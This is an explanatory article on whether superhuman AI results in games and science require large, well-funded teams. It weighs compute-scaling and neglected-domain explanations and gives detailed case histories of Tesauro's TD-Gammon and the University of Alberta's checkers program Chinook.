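# Superhuman game and science results achieved by small teams on modest budgets

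## What the small-team cases are meant to test

Since the 1990s, computer programs have overtaken the strongest human players at checkers, chess, Go, poker and other games. Machine learning, in which a program improves from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote, has also beaten older techniques in parts of science, such as weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Large companies built the most famous of these systems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But university groups, or just one or two people, built a fair number of the others. Gerald Tesauro wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon alone, and two people at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the poker program Libratus.

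Those smaller projects help test a common explanation of why AI sometimes passes human level in a domain so quickly. The big-team explanation is that a large, well-funded team started working on the domain. On this view, the fast progress came from new spending on people and machines rather than from the domain suddenly becoming easier.

### The case for money

Protein structure is about the best example a defender could choose. Researchers test their prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. DeepMind first entered in 2018 with its system AlphaFold and took first place, finishing well ahead of the runner-up in the category for novel protein shapes, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13* by Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed. Small academic groups had long dominated the field, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.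 In that article, the computational biologist Jinbo Xu describes DeepMind's 2018 approach as broadly similar to that of other teams using AI. If the teams had roughly the same ideas, DeepMind's resources look like the reason it won.

DeepMind won with the smaller team. AlQuraishi counted about ten researchers there, while the academics they competed against probably numbered in the low hundreds. DeepMind's advantages were more likely computing power, engineering support and the freedom to put ten people on one system, so "big" in this case has to mean something other than staff.

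The AI pioneer Rich Sutton made the general case for scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods that scale with computing power than from researchers' attempts to build their own knowledge into programs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes the essay and adds that more computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, so spending on it yields new ideas as well as larger models. OpenAI calculated that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017.

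The most careful recent statement concerns language models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. These laboratories might invent better algorithms faster, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that all three together would close the gap. The last two methods also work only if a richer laboratory has gone first.

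Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That fits the big-team explanation, but it would also be true if companies had hired most of the people with good ideas.

### What would count against it

A rival explanation is that the domain was neglected. When hardly anyone has worked on a problem, many easy gains remain, and the first serious attempt will look like a major advance whoever makes it. A large team may then get credit for something that three graduate students would have done a year later.

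A small team's success can show that a large team was unnecessary in that domain, but not that DeepMind's money was wasted in Go. A full counterexample has to meet three conditions. The program must be superhuman, which means it reliably beats the best human players or, in science, the best earlier method. The team must have been small in the resources that mattered, which may not be the number of names on the paper. And no large laboratory can have already developed and published the method. If one had, the small project is still evidence of how cheaply a known method can be reproduced, but it is very little evidence of who could have developed the method first.

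Speed matters too, because the big-team explanation is about speed, and a small group that succeeds after decades of work doesn't contradict it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from human beginner to superhuman level at about 49 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts it at more than 30 years for Go. Since the whole process was slow even in games where a large company completed it, the big-team explanation can only sensibly apply to the last stage, from strong human play to beyond the champion.

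### Why forecasters care

If money and staff drive fast progress, forecasters can predict it by watching spending, because companies announce budgets and data centres take years to build. But a small group can make a surprising advance that no budget would have revealed if progress depends on ideas instead.

One forecast has already gone wrong by underestimating algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI with human-level general abilities, and when somebody could afford it, with the answer centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, draws on a report card by John Crox to identify the mistake. Cotra came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the falling price of computing, but she assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of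 computing about 30% more useful every year, and the later estimate was 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main component. With the newer figures, a descendant of her model gives 2030.

So a forecast can be right about the money, wrong about the ideas, and off by some twenty years. That doesn't show that small teams supplied the ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open language models and found that about half needed no more computing than the training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This suggests that small groups could contribute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains, and that the large gains grew with the amount of computing available, which favours whoever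 has most of it. The Transformer, the neural-network design underneath today's language models, fits both findings. Its inventors trained it on one machine with eight processors, and its advantage over the older design widens as the training run grows.

Steven Byrnes is at the far end. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that a new kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability with perhaps 0–30 person-years of research, and that training it might take a single gaming graphics card. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. Game programs are one of the few places to check whether a handful of people has ever made such a jump in anything, though they can't settle a dispute about general intelligence.

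### How the programs learn and play

Most of the game programs combine a few standard parts. A value function estimates how good a position is for a player, for instance as a 60% chance of winning. A policy gives each possible move in that position a probability.

Search means working out possible continuations during play before choosing a move. In a game like chess, the program tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops partway, applies the value function to the positions it has reached, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. The policy reduces the number of positions to search. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means 810,000 positions; a policy that keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn cuts that to 625.

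Programmers used to write value functions by hand, and some later programs learned theirs from records of human games. In self-play, a program learns from games against copies of itself. After each game, it adjusts the value function to better predict the winner from the positions in that game, and shifts the policy towards moves that turned out well, so it starts the next game slightly stronger. The method needs no human examples, and the opponent is always about as strong as the program. But it needs a great many games, and each takes computing time.

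### Four ways of being small

Compute is the amount of calculation used, regardless of price. It is usually measured in processors multiplied by time. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. A GPU-day is one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which most neural networks train, running for a day, and a GPU-year is 8,760 GPU-hours. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), a study of ancient Chinese writing, counts two GPUs running for 18 hours as 36 GPU-hours and five such runs as 180, and lists failed or exploratory jobs separately. A GPU from 2025 does far more in a day than one from 2015, so comparisons across years work better in FLOP, the count of individual arithmetic operations.

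The easiest way to measure a project's size is to count people, usually the paper's authors. This count misses engineers, volunteers and anyone who left before publication.

Final-run cost is the price of the one training run that produced the published system, and it is the figure people usually repeat. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the training of its language model V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this excludes earlier research and ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. The figure also excludes salaries.

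Total compute includes failed runs, experiments and any machines that a university or sponsor lent for free. It can be much larger than the compute used in the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These estimates cover only three firms and have wide error bars, and nobody knows whether academic projects are similar. If they are, a project's full computing cost would be roughly four to ten times the cost of its final run.

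Inherited results come last and are the hardest to price. They are published methods, code, data or trained models that a team received from others for free. Barnett concedes that his estimates leave out unsuccessful experiments and the compute used for the earlier work that each innovation builds on.

A hypothetical project shows how widely the measures can differ. Two doctoral students build a champion board game program. Their final run uses eight GPUs for five days, or 960 GPU-hours, which costs about $1,900 at $2 an hour. Before that, they made 300 trial runs averaging 400 GPU-hours each on a cluster lent by their university. Those runs used 120,000 GPU-hours, with a rental value of $240,000. The students also started from a free network that a company had trained for 2 million GPU-hours, worth $4 million at the same rate. A headline could accurately describe the result as the work of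 two students with $1,900 of computing or as a $4 million project, depending on which computing it counts.

There is no official cut-off for a small team or a modest budget. Ten authors or fewer is a reasonable limit for a small team, and a modest budget is one that an ordinary research grant or a university computing centre could cover, including the cost of any borrowed machines.

### Close to the best, superhuman, solved

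Players' strength usually appears as an Elo rating, a scale on which only differences matter. If one player's rating is higher by *D* points, that player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76%, rising to about 91% with a 400-point lead. Human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest AI Impacts lists. Ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared, so a program that has only played other programs has no meaningful rating against people.

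A program is close to the best humans when it beats most experts and can challenge a champion without being the clear favourite. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) places StarCraft programs at "high professional" level after about 21 years of progress from beginner strength, which is close to the best humans but not superhuman. A superhuman program reliably beats the very best players, and short matches are poor evidence of that. In a game without draws, a program exactly as strong as the champion would have a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five.

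A game is solved when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play and a strategy that guarantees it. This is a much stronger condition than superhuman play, because a superhuman program may still lose to a better program, while no opponent can beat the guarantee in a solved game. In a two-player game with hidden cards, such as heads-up poker, the guarantee holds only on average, because luck decides individual hands. Weather forecasting has a best method so far but no equivalent of a solution.

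Most of the evidence on small teams comes from eight game programs, and the rest comes from several results in weather forecasting, protein structure and mathematics. Each program's author count comes from the main paper on it; Chinook's comes from the 1996 account of its world title.

| Program | Year | Domain | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1 |
| Chinook | 1994 | Checkers | 4 |
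| DeepStack | 2017 | Two-player poker | 10 |
| Libratus | 2017 | Two-player poker | 2 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | Six-player poker | 2 |
| KataGo | 2019 | Go | 1 |
| Ataraxos | 2025 | Stratego | 5 |
| Straka and Schmid's agent | 2025 | Generals.io | 2 |

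## TD-Gammon: one researcher and a small network that learned by playing itself

Gerald Tesauro wrote TD-Gammon, the earliest of these eight programs, at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in the early 1990s. It began with random moves, learned from games against itself, and within about two years played backgammon almost as well as the world's best players.

Backgammon is a race between two players. Each has 15 pieces on a track of 24 spaces and moves them in the opposite direction to the other player, according to a roll of two dice. The first to take all their pieces off the far end wins. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, but a player can't land on a space held by two or more enemy pieces. Winning before the opponent has taken off a single piece is a "gammon" and counts double. Players may also offer to double the stakes during a game. Because games can be worth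 different amounts, players keep score in points.

The dice make it hard for a backgammon program to search many turns ahead. A player can roll 21 different combinations, with about 20 legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by about 400. Looking three turns ahead means roughly 43,000 positions in chess and 64 million in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) states that even the fastest supercomputers of the time could not search to a useful depth. A company could not reach the top level through computing power, as IBM later did in chess. The program had to judge positions well with almost no search, so it needed a very good value function.

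Such judgement usually came from human experts. Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained networks on positions that an expert had evaluated. Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for programs, but it still played only at a strong intermediate human level. Tesauro then had TD-Gammon learn by playing itself instead of from expert examples.

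### From the board to a move

TD-Gammon's value function was a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers, or weights. Its input was a list of 198 numbers describing the board. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains the code. Four numbers describe White's pieces on each point:

- The first is 1 if there is exactly one piece.
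- The second is 1 if there are two or more.
- The third is 1 if there are exactly three.
- The fourth is (*n* − 3)/2 if there are *n* pieces and *n* is greater than three.

A lone piece becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, and a stack of five becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. Encoding both colours on all 24 points this way takes 192 numbers. Six more record the pieces waiting to re-enter after a hit, the pieces already off the board, and whose turn it is.

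Between input and output sat one layer of hidden units, 40 of them in the first full version. Each hidden unit multiplied every input by a weight, added up the products and squeezed the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the function

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The output unit combined the 40 hidden values in the same way to estimate the probability that White would win. This network had about 8,000 weights. In practice, Tesauro used four outputs so that the program could distinguish single wins from gammons, which score double, and choose a risky move when the double score was worth it.

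To choose a move, the program listed every legal way to play its roll, ran the network on each resulting position, and chose the move that led to the best estimate for the side to move. It had no separate policy. During training, the same network chose the moves for both players.

### Learning from the next prediction

A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, and the result comes only at the end, so the program has to work out which of its earlier estimates were wrong. Temporal-difference learning, which Rich Sutton (who later wrote "The Bitter Lesson") set out in 1988, uses each prediction to correct the one before it. If the network gives White a 52% chance of winning and, one move later, a 60% chance, then 52% was probably too low, and the network can learn from that immediately.

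Sutton's algorithm TD(λ) changes the weights after every move by

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *w* stands for the weights and *Y*ₜ for the network's estimate at position *t*. The gradient ∇*Y*ₖ measures how strongly each weight affects the estimate for position *k*. The learning rate α keeps each change small. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At 0 it affects only the latest estimate, and at 1 it affects all earlier estimates equally. In the journal paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

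Suppose the network estimates White's chances at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60 in three successive positions, and the gradient for one weight is 0.2 at the first position and 0.3 at the second. The weighted sum of the gradients is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, and the difference between the last two predictions is 0.08, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.44, or about 0.0035. The other weights are each corrected in the same way.

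At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction. If White wins from the third position, where the gradient is, say, 0.25, the error is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The sum is now 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.558, and the weight rises by about 0.022, six times as much as before.

The method was not guaranteed to work. Mathematicians had proved convergence only for simpler, linear networks, and because the program played itself, its opponent changed as it learned. The first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves.

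### With and without human features

The first runs gave the network only the raw board. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, the shorter conference paper of 1991, Tesauro measured progress against Gammontool, a commercial program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. An untrained network won 1% of its games against Gammontool. After 200,000 games of self-play, the 40-unit network won 66.2%. An expert-trained network with the same input code, which learned from over 15,000 positions, won 59.4% at best. The self-taught network also beat the expert-trained one 55% to 45% over 10,000 games and tied with Neurogammon.

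That is strong intermediate play from a program that nobody had taught any strategy. Tesauro called the approach "knowledge-free", which is nearly right, but the input encoding singles out lone pieces and blocked points, which any player would recognize as important. *Applications and Case Studies* adds that designing the encoding took substantial knowledge of how neural networks work.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features to the input, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. A network with 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights, trained for more than 300,000 games, won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. Self-play from the raw board alone had reached only an intermediate level. Every version that later played champions also used these human-designed features, and the later ones added some search.

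### Against the experts

Later versions of TD-Gammon had bigger networks, longer training and deeper search. Versions with two-ply search (a ply is one move by one side) took the four or five most promising moves, considered the opponent's possible rolls and best replies, and averaged the results. The figures below for hidden units, training games and results come from *Applications and Case Studies*, except the training figure for version 0.0, which comes from Tesauro.

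| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Search | Opponents | Result for TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 40 | 200,000 | 1 ply | Neurogammon | Even |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | 2 ply | Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester, Joe Russell and others | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2 ply | Bill Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
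| 3.0 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 3 ply | Neil Kazaross | +6 points in 20 games |

Robertie, Magriel and Russell were former world champions. Robertie trailed in the 40-game session until the last game, when he got ahead.

The trend is impressive, but these matches were short. Two equal players would often finish 40 games five or six points apart, even without gammons or doubled stakes. A weaker player can also win a short match. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG won one against the reigning world champion, but Robertie later estimated that it would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players.

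Expert analysis of the moves is better evidence. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to the best humans, and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of them. He thought it would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired. Woolsey, then among the top few players in the world, went through dozens of its games and told Tesauro that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". Woolsey still found mistakes in endings, where a person can calculate the odds.

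TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point, at the risk of a hit. TD-Gammon instead moved one of its two rearmost pieces a single step, which it would have been unlikely to learn by imitating experts. A few top players tried the move and won tournaments, and by 1995 the old one had almost disappeared.

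TD-Gammon came close to the top humans in the early 1990s, but no match showed that it had passed them. In 1998, version 3.1, with 160 hidden units, lost a 100-game exhibition to Davis by 8 points, largely because of one bad double. Jay Scott's survey *the neural net backgammon programs*, last updated in January 2001, still placed a program unquestionably stronger than any human in the future.

A year later, however, Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) rated TD-Gammon with shallow search above the best human players and reported that at least two other neural-network programs also appeared superhuman. The evidence for TD-Gammon came from rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. *Applications and Case Studies* reports that, by this test, version 3.1 had a "lopsided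 advantage" over top humans in moving pieces and a "slight edge" in doubling.

That suggests programs overtook the best human players sometime between the mid-1990s and 2002. The date is uncertain because rollouts measure the quality of decisions rather than match wins, and the program doing the rollout makes mistakes. Experts nevertheless trusted rollouts for most positions, even from weaker programs.

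### Why backgammon suited the method

A program that learns by playing itself can stop improving. In a game without chance, two copies may play much the same game repeatedly, and a terrible strategy can seem sound if neither copy ever exploits its weaknesses. Dice prevent this by putting the players in positions they would not otherwise reach.

Backgammon games also end eventually even when both players move at random, because pieces only go backwards when the opponent hits them. Random play in some other games could continue forever, but in backgammon the network always gets a real result to learn from.

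Backgammon's value function is also smooth, meaning that moving one piece by one point usually changes the chance of winning only a little. In chess, the true value of a position is a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn can change one into another, which is much harder for a network to approximate. Tesauro found that the network first learned simple additive rules, such as "lone pieces are bad", which were enough for it to play better than a typical human beginner. It learned the exceptions later.

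Smoothness also helps to explain how the network could play well when its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point and good play depends on much finer differences. The positions it compared in any one turn were nearly identical, so its errors were nearly identical too and mostly cancelled out. Tesauro gives an example with two moves whose true winning chances are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the better move despite its large errors, while estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 would be far more accurate but lead it to pick the worse one.

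### A much simpler learner

If the game was this helpful, perhaps the learning algorithm deserved less of the credit. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with about the crudest method available, hill-climbing. They took a network with 20 hidden units and set all 3,980 weights to zero. Then they repeated three steps:

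1. Add random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. Play a few games between the two, in pairs with the same dice and the sides swapped.
3. If the challenger wins enough of them, at first three out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network reached about 45%. The first success depended partly on a lucky schedule for making the test stricter. Only one of ten repeat runs with the same schedule produced a competitive player. When they tied the schedule to the challengers' success rate instead, all ten runs produced one.

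Pollack and Blair believed that this roughly matched Tesauro's raw-board networks of 1992, and they concluded that the game and the self-play set-up were the main causes of TD-Gammon's success. They noted that the likely winner of a backgammon game often changes. As long as the two sides can still hit each other, a player's winning chances typically stay between 15% and 85%, so almost every position can still be won or lost and offers something to learn. They did not claim that hill-climbing was as good as temporal-difference learning in general. They advised testing any successful set-up with the weakest possible algorithm before deciding what caused the success.

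Tesauro replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), in which he ran his old networks against Pubeval under the same conditions. The network with 20 hidden units won 55.7% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% corresponded to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

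He also argued that a network that cannot even equal Pubeval, which uses only additive rules, has probably learned nothing beyond such rules. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, he got 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the hidden units did little more than addition.

The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar strength, but not the more interesting observation that noise and a handful of games per round can produce a decent backgammon player. The game seems to have made early progress easy for almost any learner, while temporal-difference learning supplied much of the later improvement. Pollack and Blair had also borrowed most of Tesauro's board encoding, so their experiment does not show how much the encoding contributed.

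### One author, one workstation, one large employer

Tesauro worked alone, though several of the world's best players gave him free expert criticism that few university projects could have attracted.

The computing was also modest. The 40-unit raw-board network took two weeks to train on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, and the 80-unit network with features took over a month for its 300,000 games. At that rate, the 1.5 million games behind version 2.1 would have taken at least five months on the same machine. The whole run would come to roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, assuming about 1,100 position evaluations per game and 50,000 arithmetic operations per evaluation. A current data-centre GPU can do that in seconds. Tesauro published no total that includes his trial runs.

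IBM was a huge company and paid Tesauro's salary, but there is little sign that its size made the difference. It seems to have provided a few years of one researcher's time. According to Pollack and Blair, IBM kept the trained weights as a trade secret, except for using them to help sell its OS/2 operating system. They also mention that Justin Boyan reproduced the result for research purposes, in work they cite as a 1992 Cambridge master's thesis.

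The largest result Tesauro inherited was Sutton's learning algorithm, TD(λ). Tech Monitor reported that Sutton worked at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. Tesauro also used backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradients, and a doubling formula from the 1970s. The idea of learning a board game through self-play went back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. But Tesauro did not inherit a working system. His 1991 paper was apparently the first to apply TD(λ) to a complex task, and he could not predict from existing theory whether it would work.

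TD-Gammon is a strong counterexample to the big-team explanation in team size and originality, but a weaker one in strength of play, because the versions that made it famous were only nearly superhuman. Neglect of the game also partly explains its success. Most commercial backgammon programs of the time lost well over a point per game to world-class players, which left plenty of room for improvement.

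### Chess and Go

Other small teams almost immediately tested whether Tesauro's method would work elsewhere. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski began by copying his approach on a 9×9 board instead of the standard 19×19. Because Go has no dice, they had to add randomness to the choice of moves. Their plain 40-unit network needed 659,000 training games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak free program.

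They did far better after building facts about Go into the network. Patterns of stones mean much the same wherever they appear on the board, so the new network reused the same weights across it. It also predicted the fate of every point instead of just the final score. The network had fewer than 500 weights, and after 3,000 training games against two existing programs, it beat a commercial program set to a low playing level. It learned much more efficiently than the earlier network but was still far weaker than a strong human player.

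Results in chess were also poor. Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess learned by playing against an existing chess program, and another program, KnightCap, did somewhat better. In a survey, Scott called the attempts in chess and Go discouraging compared with backgammon. *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* (Matthews, 2006) still reported "little success" in both games.

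Tesauro had expected the method to have trouble with chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends so heavily on the pieces around it that simple additive rules might play worse than a beginner. The network would then lack the useful first step it had in backgammon. Many chess positions also require exact calculation, which TD-Gammon did badly. Self-play eventually produced superhuman Go programs, including KataGo, but they also used much larger networks and far more search.

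## Chinook: search, endgame databases and years of borrowed computers

In checkers, as in chess, a single miscalculation can lose the game, so the game was a poor fit for a program like TD-Gammon, which evaluated positions well but hardly searched. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in June 1989. The program learned almost nothing by itself and relied instead on deep search and a huge database of solved endgames. It became world champion in 1994, and in 2007 the group proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw.

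Each player starts with 12 pieces, called checkers, on the dark squares of a chessboard. A checker moves one square diagonally forward. A checker that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backwards. Players capture by jumping over an enemy piece, and must capture whenever they can. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

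Hardly anyone else was working on checkers. In 1962 Arthur Samuel's program won one game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master, and the press reported that computers had conquered checkers. Nealy won a rematch a year later without losing a game. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, call the belief that checkers was finished a major obstacle to later research, because most people who might have studied it turned to chess.

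### Search

Chinook used alpha-beta search, which chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth but skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The value function scores the resulting positions from White's side:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
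| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| B | +1 | Not examined | At most +1 |

Black would answer A with the first reply, so A is worth 3 to White. Black's first reply to B leaves White with only 1. The second reply could make B even worse for White but not better, so White can choose A without examining it. In a deeper search, the skipped position might have millions of others below it.

If there are *b* moves at every turn, looking *d* plies ahead means *b*ᵈ final positions. When the program happens to try the best move first everywhere, and *d* is even, alpha-beta needs only

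$$2b^{d/2} - 1$$

With eight possible moves a turn and a search ten plies deep, that is about 65,000 positions instead of 1.1 billion. In tournament games Chinook searched at least 19 plies ahead on average, and much further along lines that looked important.

### Value function and opening book

The value function added up about 25 features of a position, with different weights for each of four phases of the game. The team chose the features and weights after long discussions with a checkers expert. They also tried neural networks and other automatic ways to set the weights, but hand tuning worked better.

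About half of the function's worst errors involved one tactic, in which a player gives up a checker to capture two. The team worked out 8 million versions of this tactic in advance and stored the answers in a one-megabyte table. The table and a few extra patterns removed roughly three-quarters of the major errors.

Chinook's opening book held 60,000 positions. Most came from published checkers analysis that Martin Bryant, who wrote the commercial program Colossus, had collected over the years. Chinook spent months checking them and corrected several hundred.

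### Endgame databases

An endgame database records whether each position with a few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw for the side to move. The computation runs backwards from finished games, in a procedure called retrograde analysis. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, describe how to build the database for *N* pieces once all the smaller ones exist:

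1. Mark every *N*-piece position as unknown.
2. If the side to move can capture, look up the resulting positions in the smaller databases and take the best result. Captures are compulsory, so this settles about half the positions.
3. Go through the others. A position is a win if any move leads to a loss for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, or if there is no legal move.
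4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.
5. Mark whatever is still unknown as a draw.

If Black is to move in position P and has no legal move, P is a loss for Black. If White can move from position Q to P, Q is a win for White. If all of Black's moves in position R lead to Q, R is a loss for Black, and so on back through the game. Positions where both sides can move their kings back and forth forever are never marked in step 3, so they end up as draws.

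Chess programmers had pioneered this method, but it was more useful in checkers, where forced captures clear the board quickly. Chinook's search often reached the databases within a few moves of the start of a game. In *Reviving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1991) attributed Chinook's strength largely to brute force and thought the databases made up for much of its weakness in knowledge.

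### The matches with Marion Tinsley

The world champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only five games since 1950. In 1990 Chinook came second to him at the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge him for the title. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human title, so Tinsley resigned his and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

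| Date | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990 (exhibition) | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| August 1992 | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| August 1994 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Chinook lost the 1990 exhibition because of its tenth move in one game. Tinsley immediately told the team that they would regret the move. Schaeffer writes in *Checkers* that the program did not detect the trouble until 34 plies later, far beyond its search depth.

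Tinsley won the 1992 match in London by 20.5 to 18.5. The team blamed opening mistakes for three of Chinook's four losses, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. In the 1994 rematch in Boston, the first six games were draws. Tinsley then felt ill and resigned the match and the title, which made Chinook champion by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995. Chinook defended the title twice against Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player.

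Neither the forfeit nor Chinook's record of two wins, one loss and 49 draws in the two title defences shows that it was superhuman. But nearly every checkers game between top players is a draw, so a superhuman program can at best win occasionally and almost never lose. Chinook was doing that by about 1995. It had lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but Schaeffer and Lake later counted one loss in its last 242 games against the strongest players. Against Ron King, it had seven wins, nine draws and no losses. The American federation rated it 80 points above King, the highest-rated human, which implies an expected score of about 61% against him.

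So 1995 or 1996 is a fairer date than 1994. Nobody can say whether the 1994 program would have beaten a healthy Tinsley.

### Proving that checkers is a draw

The unfinished match gave the group a reason to solve the game, since a program that cannot lose would be at least as good as any player. By 1996 it had databases covering all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces. Schaeffer suspended the work in 1997 for lack of computing power and memory, according to IEEE Spectrum, and restarted it in 2001. By 2005 the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

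A second search worked forwards from the opening to reach the endgame databases. A proof that Black can at least draw needs only one good Black move in each position, but it must cover every possible White reply. Together with a matching proof for White, it shows that neither side can force a win. These proofs can skip most of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

The difficulty was knowing which positions the proof would need. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Solving Checkers*, found that neither alpha-beta nor proof-number search, which always works on the line that looks easiest to prove, was effective alone. They combined the two:

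1. Chinook's ordinary alpha-beta search scored a position.
2. If one side was far ahead, the system provisionally treated the position as a win for that side and moved on. Otherwise, proof-number search tried to establish the exact result.
3. Once this produced a complete provisional proof, the system raised the lead that counted as a win and filled in the new gaps.
4. It kept raising the threshold until nothing provisional was left.

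In January 2005 the group used this method to solve its first opening, which was a draw. Tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves, which gives roughly 300 openings, but the full proof needed only 19. The group kept an average of about 50 computers running continuously in the final year, compared with a peak of over 200 processors in 1992. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007) reports that they finished in late April 2007, almost 18 years after the project began.

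The Chinook group proved that checkers is a draw from the starting position, and produced a strategy that guarantees either side at least a draw. Its databases hold fewer than one in ten million legal positions, so ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) was wrong to state that the group had a file covering every legal position.

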